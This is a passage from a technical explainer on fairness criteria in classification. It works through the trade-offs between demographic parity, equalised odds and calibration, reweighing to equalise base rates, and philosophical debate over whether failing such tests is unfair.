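Matsui Smola and Smola proved this trade-off in May 2026. Suppose a lender will accept gaps of up to 5 points between A and B in the selection rate and in each error rate. Informativeness can then be at most 0.10/0.3 = 0.33, compared with 0.6 for the classifier in the example. If the base-rate gap were 10 points instead of 30, the limit would be 1, which is no restriction.

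The bound cannot be improved in general, because any classifier that satisfies equalised odds meets it with equality. In the example, the selection gap is 0.18 and the error-rate gaps are zero, so the limit is 0.18/0.3 = 0.6, which equals the classifier's informativeness. The lender can reach lower points on the bound by using the classifier for a random half of applicants and rejecting the rest. This halves the TPR to 0.4, the FPR to 0.1 and the selection gap to 0.09. Informativeness falls to 0.3, which again equals the limit, 0.09/0.3.

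By this measure, no other method does better than rejecting half of the applicants without looking at them, though that is an unattractive way to be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that this approach can attain every point on the bound, up to the informativeness of the best classifier that satisfies equalised odds. A more informative classifier has to violate equalised odds, and how much informativeness it gains depends on the data.

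The result also limits attempts to remove unfairness from the data itself. Fair representation learning transforms the facts about each person into new features that are meant to hide the person's group, so that any model trained on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that this fails when base rates differ, because features that have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome, then contain no information about the outcome.

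### Tests on income and reoffending data

Matsui Smola and Smola tested the trade-off on three data sets. Adult, which is based on the 1994 US census, is a standard data set for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000. The COMPAS data cover 5,278 defendants after the usual filtering, and the California data cover the 2018 incomes of 195,665 people.

For each data set, they estimated each person's probability of a positive outcome, then searched for the best cutoffs in each group, allowing some randomness in which cutoff applied. The table shows the most informative rule they found that satisfied equalised odds exactly on the data used to fit it. The last row shows the rule's informativeness multiplied by the base-rate gap.

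| | Adult | COMPAS | California income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | Men and women | Black and white defendants | White and non-white people |
| Base-rate gap | 19.9 points | 13.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Informativeness under equalised odds | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Resulting selection gap | 12.6 points | 4.0 points | 5.5 points |

The rules for Adult and California are about equally informative, but the selection gap is more than twice as large on Adult because the base-rate gap is also more than twice as large. COMPAS has a larger base-rate gap than California but a smaller selection gap, because reoffending is much harder to predict.

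In all 30 runs, ten for each data set, the rule satisfying exact equalised odds was as informative for the harder-to-predict group as any cutoff on the score could be. The constraint made predictions less informative for the other group. On Adult, that group's informativeness could have been 0.73 without the constraint.

They also trained three kinds of fair representation and plotted the results. Every point was within the bound, which they acknowledge is no evidence for the theorem, because the bound follows from algebra and holds on any set of people. The experiment measures how close existing methods come to the bound, and most of the fair representations fell well short. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues did better. When it allowed only small violations, it came near the best trade-off that Matsui Smola and Smola's own search had found, and on the California data it slightly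 exceeded that trade-off.

A rule that meets the bound on the data used to fit it may not meet it on new people. For the rules in the table, the combined selection and error-rate gaps on new people were 1.09 times the minimum on Adult, 1.87 times on COMPAS and 1.005 times on the California data, all within the range expected from chance. However, this way of averaging the ten runs was chosen after the figures were seen, and under the alternative, the excess was statistically significant on Adult and COMPAS (p = 0.045 for both). The COMPAS test was also weak, since a rule with about 2.4 times the minimum would have passed it. Only the California result gives much reassurance that a rule will still meet the bound on new people.

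### The cost of demographic parity in errors

When base rates differ, demographic parity limits accuracy even if equalised odds isn't required. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity, the two groups' overall error rates (the share of all predictions in each group that are wrong) add up to at least the base-rate gap.

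A group's selection rate can differ from its base rate only if the classifier makes errors. If 60% of group A are real positives and the classifier selects 50%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of A. If it also selects 50% of group B, where only 30% are real positives, it must be wrong about at least 20% of B. These minimums add up to 30 percentage points, the gap between the base rates. Any other shared selection rate between 30% and 60% divides the same total differently, and a rate outside that range makes the total larger. At least one group must therefore have an error rate of 15% or more.

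This bound is attainable too. A classifier could select exactly the 600 real positives in A, and all 300 real positives plus 300 real negatives in B. Its error rates would be 0% in A and 30% in B. Because the bound adds the two rates without regard to group size, a large error rate in a small minority may barely reduce accuracy for the whole population.

If demographic parity holds only approximately, the minimum is the base-rate gap minus the selection gap. Zhao and Gordon tested this on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes. They trained a neural network to predict income while a second network tried to guess each person's gender from the first network's internal features. The first network was penalised when the guesses were good, and a larger penalty put more pressure on it to hide gender:

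| Penalty weight | Selection gap | Sum of error rates | Minimum from the bound | Error rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5% | 0.8% | 15.7% |
| 1 | 11.3 points | 28.6% | 8.4% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5% | 16.5% | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0% | 16.9% | 20.1% |

The sums are far above the minimum, so the bound is little help in estimating how much reducing the selection gap actually raises error on these data. A weight of 5 cut the gap from 18.9 to 3.2 points and added less than one point to the overall error rate. Raising the weight to 50 barely reduced the gap further and added another 3.5 points of error.

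Requiring equalised odds as well makes the minimum error much higher. In the A/B example, the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 90% instead of 30%. Only lotteries pass both tests, and the most accurate lottery rejects everyone, so it is wrong about the 60% of A and the 30% of B who are real positives. Allowing a small selection gap helps only a little. Matsui Smola and Smola derive a minimum error rate for classifiers that satisfy equalised odds exactly. With a selection gap of 5 points, this minimum is 37.5% for A and B combined. The classifier in the example has an 18-point gap and is wrong about 20% of people.

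## How evaluation on a base-rate-equalised distribution works

An evaluator can equalise the base rates in a classifier's test data, though not in the population itself. The simplest way is to give some people more weight than others.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, set out a method called reweighing, which they had developed in earlier papers. It gives everyone in a cell the same weight:

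weight = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The numerator is the share of the data the cell would make up if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is its actual share.

In the A/B example, half of the 2,000 people belong to A, and 45% of the 2,000 are real positives. If group and outcome were unrelated, A's positives would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 22.5% of the data. They actually make up 30%, so each of them gets a weight of 22.5/30 = 0.75. The same calculation for the other cells gives:

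| Cell | People | Weight | Weighted people | Selected | Weighted selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's positives | 600 | 0.75 | 450 | 480 | 360 |
| A's negatives | 400 | 1.375 | 550 | 80 | 110 |
| B's positives | 300 | 1.5 | 450 | 240 | 360 |
| B's negatives | 700 | 0.786 | 550 | 140 | 110 |

Each group now has 450 positives out of a weighted total of 1,000, so both have a base rate of 45%. The classifier selects 470 from each group, of whom 360 are real positives. The selection rate is 47% and the predictive value about 77% in both groups, as in the earlier example with this base rate, so the classifier satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity as well as equalised odds.

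Kamiran and Calders instead wanted to stop a classifier from learning the discrimination in its training data. In their example, the "outcome" is an employer's own decision, and the employer accepted four of five male applicants and two of five female applicants. They call this 40-point gap the discrimination in the data. Reweighing gives accepted women a weight of 1.5, rejected men a weight of 2, and everyone else lower weights, so that the weighted acceptance rate is 60% for both sexes.

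They applied the weights only to training data and tested the classifiers on unmodified data. On census data, a related resampling method reduced a decision tree's selection gap between men and women from 16.5 to 3.3 points and its accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. AIF360, a software toolkit for fairness methods, also offers reweighing as a step before training. Evaluation on an equalised distribution instead applies the same weights to the test data and leaves the classifier unchanged.

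### Why the conflict disappears

A group's true-positive rate depends on a single cell, its real positives. Everyone in that cell has the same weight, so the weight cancels. For group A, 360/450 and 480/600 both equal 0.8. The false-positive rate likewise depends only on the group's real negatives. Reweighing therefore leaves both rates unchanged for every group, and a classifier satisfies equalised odds on the reweighted data exactly when it does on the original data.

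Selection rates do change, because they mix two cells. If r is the common base rate after reweighing, the base-rate term of the selection-gap identity is zero, which leaves

selection gap = r × (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − r) × (FPR_A − FPR_B)

When base rates are equal, the gap in selection rates between the groups is a weighted average of the two error-rate gaps, so it can't exceed the larger one. For example, if neither error rate differs by more than 5 points between the groups, the selection rates can't either.

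An evaluator who has checked equalised odds therefore learns nothing more by checking demographic parity on the equalised distribution. The two tests no longer conflict there because reweighing removed the part of the selection gap caused by the base-rate gap. The selection gap in the deployment population is still 18 points.

Whether the gap in the original data is a problem depends partly on how those data came about. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, imagine a fair population with equal base rates that researchers can see only through a distorted data set. One such distortion is selection bias, in which a person's chance of entering the data depends on their group and outcome. Suppose the true base rate is 60% in both groups, but B's positives are two-sevenths as likely as B's negatives to enter the data. B's recorded base rate will then be 30%. Counting each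 of B's positives 3.5 times as heavily as each of its negatives restores the true rate of 60%.

Favier and colleagues prove that a model with exactly the right probabilities for the fair population can still give the two groups different average probabilities on the distorted data. It must do so if the bias lowered only one group's base rate, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. Forcing the model to satisfy demographic parity on that data would then make it worse.

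### The choice of the common base rate

Kamiran and Calders' formula keeps the overall share of positives the same, so r depends on group sizes. It is 45% when A and B have 1,000 members each, but it would be 52.5% if A had 3,000. An evaluator can also choose r freely. In a group with base rate p, weighting positives by r/p and negatives by (1 − r)/(1 − p) produces a base rate of r. If r is 60%, everyone in A has a weight of 1, while B's positives and negatives have weights of 2 and 0.57.

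If a classifier satisfies equalised odds exactly, it satisfies demographic parity at every r. Otherwise the choice matters. Suppose a classifier is better at predicting for A than for B, in both kinds of error:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 85% | 75% | +10 points |
| False-positive rate | 15% | 25% | −10 points |
| Selection rate at r = 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
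| Selection rate at r = 20% | 29% | 35% | −6 points |

At r = 50%, the two error-rate gaps cancel and demographic parity holds. At r = 20%, most of each group is negative, so the false-positive gap outweighs the true-positive gap and the classifier selects a larger share of group B. As r goes from 0% to 100%, the selection gap changes linearly from the false-positive gap to the true-positive gap. If the selection gap is zero at two different values of r, it is zero at every value, so demographic parity at two values guarantees equalised odds. Reporting the two error-rate gaps is simpler because they don't depend on r.

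The predictive value also depends on r. For the original A/B classifier, it is 77% in both groups at r = 45% but only 50% at r = 20%. Whatever value of r the evaluation uses, 86% of the applicants a lender actually selects in A will repay, and 63% of those in B.

### Equalised odds and stable performance

A reweighted data set is one of many populations that contain the same cells in different proportions. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, use the same weights and call the reweighted population the "idealised distribution". They prove that equalised odds makes a model's performance stable across a whole family of such populations. In this family, the overall share of positives and the features of the people within each cell stay fixed, while the association between group and outcome can take any strength or direction. If a model's scores satisfy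 equalised odds, its average loss is the same in all of them. (They require the whole distribution of scores to match, which is stricter than matching error rates at one cutoff.)

A classifier's overall miss rate depends on how the positives are split between groups only if its miss rate differs between those groups. If it misses 20% of the positives in both A and B, it misses 20% of all positives, however they are split. Suppose instead that it misses 10% in A and 30% in B. It then misses 17% of all positives when 600 are in A and 300 are in B, but 23% when 300 are in A and 600 are in B.

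The proof assumes that the people within each cell stay the same when the cells change size. Makar and D'Amour justify this by assuming that the outcome and the group both influence the features, which they call an anti-causal assumption. For example, pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray. One hospital may see pneumonia mainly in women and another mainly in men, but the disease should look the same in a woman's X-ray at either hospital. Makar and D'Amour warn that the relationship is different when the features cause the outcome, as when environmental risks cause heart disease.

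Conversely, they prove that if the part of the image that the disease affects can be separated from the part that reflects only sex, the best model with stable performance satisfies equalised odds. This model is also the most accurate on the idealised distribution. If it is informative, it fails demographic parity on every other population in the family.

They tested these ideas on 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients with pneumonia or no findings. For training, they left out many of the healthy women, so that 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. They then tested four neural networks on six sets of images in which those shares ranged from 10% to 95%.

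The ordinary network did best on images sampled like the training data. Its performance fell quickly as the association between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed, because it had partly learned to recognise sex instead of pneumonia. A second network, trained with the weights and a penalty for differences between the sexes, did worse than the ordinary network on images like the training data but better on those least like them. A third network, trained on the unweighted data with a penalty aimed at demographic parity, came closer to demographic parity than the second, but its performance was less stable.

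The second network came closer to satisfying equalised odds than the fourth, even though the fourth had a penalty aimed directly at it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to sample size. The direct penalty compares the sexes separately among sick and healthy patients, which leaves few of the 64 images in each batch for each comparison.

Makar and D'Amour made all the test sets by resampling one collection of images, so the people within each cell stayed the same by design. The experiment therefore shows that the training methods work when the assumption holds, but not whether it holds between real hospitals.

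### The cost of unequal weights

Makar and D'Amour caution that very different base rates produce very uneven weights, which make estimates volatile. A few people with large weights can then dominate a result. Statisticians often measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the A/B example, the effective sample size is about 1,817 out of 2,000 people, a loss of 9%. The chest X-ray training data were far more skewed, since about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. The formula gives weights from 0.38 for women with pneumonia to 6.6 for men with pneumonia, and the effective sample size is 40% of the actual size.

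This loss affects selection rates and predictive values. Reweighing doesn't change the precision of the error rates, because the weights cancel within each cell. Men with pneumonia, for example, go from 3% of the training data to 20% after reweighing, so any chance error in measuring how well a model detects their pneumonia has a much larger effect on the selection rate for men.

Reweighting cannot represent a combination of group and outcome that has no examples in the data. Makar and D'Amour therefore assume that the training data include every combination that could occur later.

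### Other ways to equalise base rates

Evaluators can also make base rates equal by changing labels, matching people on their features, or altering the features themselves. The methods differ in which rates they leave alone:

| Method | What stays fixed | What can move | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight cells, or resample at random within them | Error rates | Selection rates, predictive values | Labels are correct, and the people in each cell are typical of it |
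| Change labels | Selection rates | Error rates, predictive values | The base-rate gap comes from wrong labels, and the evaluator can tell whose are wrong |
| Match people on features | Outcomes and predictions among people with the same group and features | All of these rates | The matched features account for the base-rate gap |
| Alter the features within cells | The classifier itself | All of these rates | The altered data resemble a population worth testing on |

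Software that can't handle weights needs a resampled data set, in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. Uniform sampling, one of two resampling methods Kamiran and Calders describe, picks people at random within each cell, so it has the same effect as reweighing, apart from random variation.

Preferential sampling uses a score to find the people whose outcomes look most doubtful, such as negatives with high scores, and duplicates or removes them first. Kamiran and Calders used it only on training data, where it worked well. It would distort the error rates measured on a test set. To shrink B's negatives from 700 to 550 in the A/B example, it would remove the 150 with the highest scores. If the score were the classifier's own, these would include all 140 false positives, and B's false-positive rate would drop to zero.

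Base rates can be equalised by changing labels, which Kamiran and Calders call "massaging". This method changes the highest-scoring negatives in B to positives and the same number of the lowest-scoring positives in A to negatives. The number of changes needed in each group is the base-rate gap times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people. Here that is 0.3 × 1,000 × 1,000 / 2,000 = 150.

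If the score is again the classifier's own, the true-positive rate becomes 100% in A and 84% in B, and the false-positive rate becomes 20% in A and zero in B. A classifier that satisfied equalised odds exactly now fails it. Relabelling different people wouldn't solve the problem, because the classifier would still select the same people and the selection gap would still be 18 points. When base rates are equal, the selection gap can't exceed the larger error-rate gap, so at least one error rate must differ by 18 points or more between the groups.

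Changing labels makes sense if the labels are wrong. Favier and colleagues give the example of a US health-care algorithm that used patients' medical costs to stand for their medical needs. Less money had been spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the labels made black patients look healthier than they were. But an evaluator has to correct the labels of the right patients, since changing other people's labels could take the data even further from the truth.

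The data can sometimes rule out label errors as the explanation for a base-rate gap. Suppose that most labels are right and that errors are random among people with the same group and true label. If a tenth of group B's real positives had been recorded as negatives, no kind of person in B would always be recorded as positive. So if each group contains some kinds of people who are always recorded as positive and others who are always recorded as negative, there were no such errors, and the base rates really differ.

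Reweighing can help train a classifier on wrong labels without correcting them. *Recovering from Biased Data (2019)* considers a case in which some of group B's positives are labelled negative. Under certain conditions, training on reweighted data still finds the most accurate classifier, and so does requiring equal true-positive rates. Requiring equalised odds does not, because the mislabelled positives that the best classifier correctly selects count as false positives, which raises its measured false-positive rate in B. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning (2019)* also corrects for biased labels by reweighting the training examples without changing the labels.

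An evaluator gets no such help, because mislabelled people in the test data are still in the wrong cell after reweighing.

**Matching on features.** Suppose that people with steady incomes repay their loans 80% of the time and people with irregular incomes 20% of the time, in both groups. Two-thirds of A and one-sixth of B have steady incomes, which gives the familiar base rates of 60% and 30%. A lender selects everyone with a steady income. An evaluator could equalise the base rates at 50% by reweighting the cells, or by matching the groups so that half of each has a steady income. The table gives A's rate first, then B's:

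| | Actual population | Reweighted cells | Matched on income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 60%, 30% | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| True-positive rate | 89%, 44% | 89%, 44% | 80%, 80% |
| False-positive rate | 33%, 5% | 33%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| Selection rate | 67%, 17% | 61%, 25% | 50%, 50% |

The lender's rule has a selection gap of 37 points on the reweighted data and none on the matched data, although the base rates are the same in both. Among people who would repay, those in B are less likely to have steady incomes. Reweighing preserves this difference, and matching removes it. Which result is more relevant depends on whether the evaluator accepts the difference in incomes as a reason for selecting fewer people from B.

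Matching also makes demographic parity easy to satisfy. Any rule that uses only the matched features, even one that selects only people with irregular incomes, will select the same share of each matched group.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, examine when each kind of adjustment explains a difference in performance. They weight the whole population to resemble one group in outcomes, features or scores, then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with that on the group. If the two are equal, the adjusted variable accounts for the difference.

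If a model doesn't use group membership, and people with the same outcome have the same distribution of features in every group, the model satisfies equalised odds however good or bad it is. Adjusting for outcomes is then enough to remove the selection gap. If a gap remains after reweighing, either the model uses group membership or people with the same outcome have different distributions of features in different groups. In the income example, the distributions differ.

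Adjusting for features is enough when people with the same features have the same chance of the outcome in every group. In US census data, Pfohl and colleagues found that features explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better for models predicting income than for models predicting enrolment in public health insurance. They also warn that a poorly fitted model can pass the feature-adjusted comparison as easily as the best possible one. The comparison may miss poor performance caused by having too few members of a group in the training data.

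*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) searches for the equalised distribution on which a model does worst. It distinguishes two kinds of change to the data. "Sensitive shifting" changes only the sizes of the cells, as reweighing does. "General shifting" can also change the features of the people within them, as long as the new distribution stays within a set distance of the original. This second kind of change can raise or lower error rates. If the altered data contain more borderline applicants among B's negatives, for example, B's false-positive rate will probably go up even though the classifier is the same.

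Resampling can also change the mix of people within each cell if it balances anything besides group and outcome. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* describes test sets balanced by race, with controls for age and the prevalence of each disease. In one collection of X-rays, racial differences in the error rates for "no finding" seemed to disappear. With a fixed cutoff, equalising prevalence could have done this only by chance. Controlling for age is the likelier cause, although a new cutoff for the resampled data might also have contributed. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the models still had lower true-positive and false-positive rates for black patients.

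## What equal base rates do not guarantee

When two groups have equal base rates, an informative classifier can satisfy both demographic parity and equalised odds, but equal base rates do not guarantee that it will. If one group's outcomes are easier to predict than the other's, the most accurate classifier will usually fail equalised odds.

### When one group is easier to predict

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of each group would repay. In A, the facts on file separate 500 people with a 90% chance of repaying from 500 with a 10% chance. In B, the same facts reveal less, and separate 500 people with a 60% chance from 500 with a 40% chance. The most accurate classifier selects everyone whose chance is above 50%:

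| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 500 | 500 |
| Real positives selected | 450 | 300 |
| True-positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |

Demographic parity holds because the gaps in true and false positive rates have opposite signs and cancel in the selection rate. Equalised odds fails because each gap is 30 points. Demographic parity also depends on the cutoff here. If the lender required at least a 70% chance of repayment, it would select half of A and nobody from B.

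The lender can restore equalised odds by reversing a random 37.5% of its predictions for A. The true-positive rate in A then falls to 60% and the false-positive rate rises to 40%, the same as in B. The selection rate stays at 50%, so demographic parity still holds. The lender makes 300 more mistakes in A, and its accuracy across both groups drops from 75% to 60%.

When base rates and error rates are both equal, accuracy is the same in both groups. Because B's outcomes cannot be predicted from these facts with more than 60% accuracy, no classifier that satisfies equalised odds can exceed 60% accuracy in either group. The errors added to satisfy equalised odds do not help B's applicants, who get the same predictions as before, but better information about B would.

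### Training on balanced data

In this example, a developer could not make the classifier fairer by reweighing the training data to equalise base rates. The base rates are already equal, so everyone would get a weight of 1 and the training data would not change.

Balanced training can also fail when the weights do change. In the earlier example about incomes, the repayment rates were 80% for steady incomes and 20% for irregular ones in both groups. Reweighing to a base rate of 50% changes the rates that a model would learn:

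| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 73% | 90% |
| Irregular income | 14% | 37% |

The most accurate classifier on the reweighted data still selects everyone with a steady income and nobody else, so its error rates are as unequal as before.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* that reweighing does not guarantee fairness when a developer then trains for accuracy, because it ignores people's features. They also acknowledge that it still performs well on standard benchmarks. Reweighing is more likely to work in cases like the one Makar and D'Amour assumed for chest X-rays, where a model can separate signs of disease from signs of a patient's sex.

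### Fair scores and their cost

Unequal predictability causes the same problem for scores. The most accurate score gives each person the share of real positives among people with the same features, which is 0.9 or 0.1 in A and 0.6 or 0.4 in B. This score is calibrated, but it isn't balanced, because real positives receive an average score of 0.82 in A and 0.52 in B. Kleinberg and colleagues measure a score's loss by its distance from each person's real outcome, and note that every other calibrated score has a larger loss. Meeting all three of their conditions therefore reduces accuracy even at equal base rates, unless the most accurate score is already balanced.

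Giving everyone a score of 0.5 is fair in this example but useless. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a more informative fair score exists exactly when there are two informative calibrated scores that lean in opposite directions, or one that leans in neither. A score leans towards a group if the actual positives in that group have a higher average score than those in the other group. When two scores lean in opposite directions, using each for a random share of people cancels the difference.

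In the example, the most accurate score gives real positives a higher average in A than in B. A second score could give everyone in A 0.5 and leave B's scores unchanged, so real positives would average 0.50 in A and 0.52 in B. If the lender uses the accurate score for a random sixteenth of applicants and the second score for the rest, real positives average 0.52 in both groups. But fifteen out of every sixteen people in A now have an uninformative score, so the average distance between score and outcome in A rises from 0.18 to 0.48, the same as in B.

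This solution gives different scores to people with identical features, which may be hard to defend to them. If people with the same features must share a score, the only fair option in the example is to give everyone 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, with many kinds of people, even deciding whether a more informative fair option exists is NP-complete. No known method solves every such case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

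The proof converts a known hard problem, Subset Sum, into a fairness problem. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. For each number, the proof adds to one group two kinds of people whose chances of being positive are nearly equal. Giving both kinds the same score lowers the average score of that group's positives by an amount proportional to the number. The other group's average sets the target. A fair and informative score then exists only if some of the numbers add up to the target. This result concerns the worst case, so real data sets may be much easier.

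Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether an efficient algorithm exists when people with the same features can receive different scores. If the features reveal each person's group, as in the example, the problem is easy to solve by making the better-predicted group's scores less informative until the averages match. The problem is hard when members of both groups share features and the scoring procedure has no other information about group. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a solution for this case. The algorithm that Reich and Vijaykumar applied to COMPAS does not require balance, so it doesn't solve the problem.

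### Distributions on which the best classifier is fair

Sharma and colleagues ask what a distribution would need, beyond equal base rates, for the most accurate classifier to also be fair. They call a distribution "ideal" if the best classifier on it exactly satisfies a chosen fairness test for every weighting of false positives against false negatives. The weighting determines the classifier's cutoff. For example, a lender that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan should approve only people with more than a 90% chance of repaying.

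A distribution is ideal if both groups have the same share of people at each level of risk. Every cutoff then gives both groups the same selection rate and error rates. Because true risks are calibrated, Theorem 1.1 implies that equalised odds can hold at every cutoff only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Equal base rates don't guarantee that it will, as the lender's data show.

For a single feature that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) in each cell, Sharma and colleagues reduce the requirement to three equations. Write μ₁ and μ₀ for the feature's averages among a group's real positives and real negatives, σ₁ and σ₀ for its standard deviations, and p for the base rate. The following must be the same in both groups:

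- (μ₀ − μ₁)/σ₁, the distance between the averages relative to the spread
- σ₁/σ₀, the ratio of the two spreads
- p/(1 − p), the ratio of positives to negatives

They present these equations as necessary and sufficient for equal true-positive rates at every cost setting. The equations also guarantee demographic parity and equalised odds. (The first is slightly too strict, since the distance can have opposite signs in the two groups. A classifier that knows a person's group can simply read the feature in reverse.)

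For example, suppose the feature is a test score, the base rate is 50% everywhere, and both kinds of error are equally costly:

| | Group A | Group B, ideal | Group B, not ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average among positives | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| Average among negatives | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation in each cell | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Best cutoff | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| True-positive rate | 84% | 84% | 69% |
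| False-positive rate | 16% | 16% | 31% |

In the ideal case, B's positives have lower test scores than A's, but the test separates positives from negatives equally well in both groups. The best classifier uses a different cutoff for each group, so it requires each person's group as an input. The guarantee doesn't cover a classifier that applies one cutoff to everybody.

When a distribution isn't ideal, Sharma and colleagues look for the nearest one that is. They first equalise the base rates by reweighing, then alter the features. They measure the change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Changing only the disadvantaged group, which they call "affirmative action", is a problem computers can solve efficiently. Changing all four cells is harder, but it can alter the data less. In one simulation with a large selection gap, it achieved exact fairness and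 stayed close to the original distribution, while changing only the disadvantaged group moved the data much further.

A classifier that is fair on the altered data may still be unfair to real applicants. Sharma and colleagues bound its gap in true-positive rates on the original data by the square root of eight times the divergence. This bound is weak, since a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of 28 percentage points. It can also fail for a small group, whose features can change a lot while the divergence for the whole data set stays tiny.

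They also tested the idea on short online biographies, using the internal representations of the language model Llama-2 7B to predict each person's profession. Shifting and rescaling these representations towards an ideal distribution reduced the gap in true-positive rates between men and women in every profession. Accuracy was between 77% and 79%, about the same as with rival methods, and in many professions the gap was no larger than with those methods. The theory guarantees exact fairness only when its assumptions about the distribution hold and the classifier is the best possible, so reducing the gaps without eliminating them is a reasonable result on real text.

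In a second experiment, they tried to make another language model write more joyful film reviews. The original method worked less well for horror films than for comedies. A moderate adjustment improved the horror reviews, but a large one made the method less effective.

### Whether failing a test is unfair

Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that a perfectly fair predictor can fail almost every test, even at equal base rates. If he is right, a failed test is not always a defect to remove, although all of this work treats it as one. In his example, each person receives a random coin, with a label that gives its true chance of landing heads. Everyone then goes at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on each person's label as their score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other predictor can be expected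 to do as well.

Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B has 10 people with 0.6 and 10 with 0.4. If the coins land in proportion to their labels, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. Treating heads as the positive outcome gives:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of real positives | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of real negatives | 0.31 | 0.48 |
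| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Real positives among the selected | 75% | 60% |
| Real negatives among the unselected | 88% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |

Hedden lists eleven criteria from the literature. The predictor satisfies only calibration within groups, and he concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. The predictor does worse in room B because the coins there have chances of heads closer to 0.5, much as the lender did worse in group B. Predictive parity fails even though the scores are exactly right.

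Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group. He allows that decisions based on a fair predictor can be unjust, and that failing a test may be evidence of unfairness. Unlike race or gender, the rooms in his example have no history of oppression and no influence on the coins. He expects real groups with equal base rates to have more similar risks than his two rooms do.

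In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) reply that the labels differ morally from most real predictions. A coin's chance of heads can be measured by tossing that coin many times, but a court can't release the same defendant over and over to measure their risk. Tools such as COMPAS instead estimate a person's risk from what other people did. Viganò and colleagues think this needs a justification because it fails to treat people as individuals. Similarly, a car insurer charges a careful driver more because other people of the same age have accidents. The benefits may justify such predictions, but perhaps only if the harm from errors is shared fairly between groups, and equalised odds might be the right test of that.

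This reply allows that equalised odds could be necessary but doesn't show that it is. Hedden's second version of the argument is harder to answer this way. It takes any calibrated predictor of reoffending, including one built from other people's records, and assigns the defendants at random to two rooms. The predictor may fail the same tests, but it still isn't unfair to anyone because of their room.

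Changing what counts as an actual positive can also make equalised odds hold. If a positive is someone whose coin favours heads, whether or not it lands that way, the predictor makes no errors in either room, so equalised odds holds even though the base rates become 60% and 50%. This works for coins because their chances of heads are on the labels. An auditor usually sees only whether a borrower repaid, and cannot check the borrower's true chance of repaying.

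Other critics dispute the special status of calibration. Hedden defends it on the ground that a score should have the same value as evidence whatever a person's group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Suppose 100 people in A and 100 in B have a score of 0.5, and half of each group repay, so the score is calibrated in both. But if 70% of the young people and 30% of the older people repay, the score is too low for the young people and too high for the older people. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every possible group, because for any other predictor one can define a group that contains only the people it got wrong. Hu finds the same difficulty in other group criteria meant to show fairness to individuals.

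*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also resists giving calibration priority. It tentatively suggests that in some cases with unequal base rates, decision makers should be allowed to equalise error rates even if this breaks calibration.

A proposal by Lazar and Stone, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps to distinguish the coins from more troubling cases. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably harming predictions for the advantaged group. Nobody can improve accuracy on the coin labels. But a lender that knows little about B's applicants may be able to learn more, and if B is disadvantaged, the lender's failure to try would be a reason for complaint.

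Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, argues that all these criteria provide evidence of fairness or unfairness but none defines it. How much a result matters depends on the task and on what people know about the setting. On this view, the 30-point gap would be a reason for the lender to investigate why B is harder to predict before deciding whether the classifier is unfair.

### Whether passing every test is enough

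In May 2026, Matsui Smola and Smola proved that if the groups' features have different distributions, a classifier that meets every fairness criterion on a finite list will still fail some criterion that the list leaves out. They call this the Pokémon theorem, and it applies at equal base rates too.

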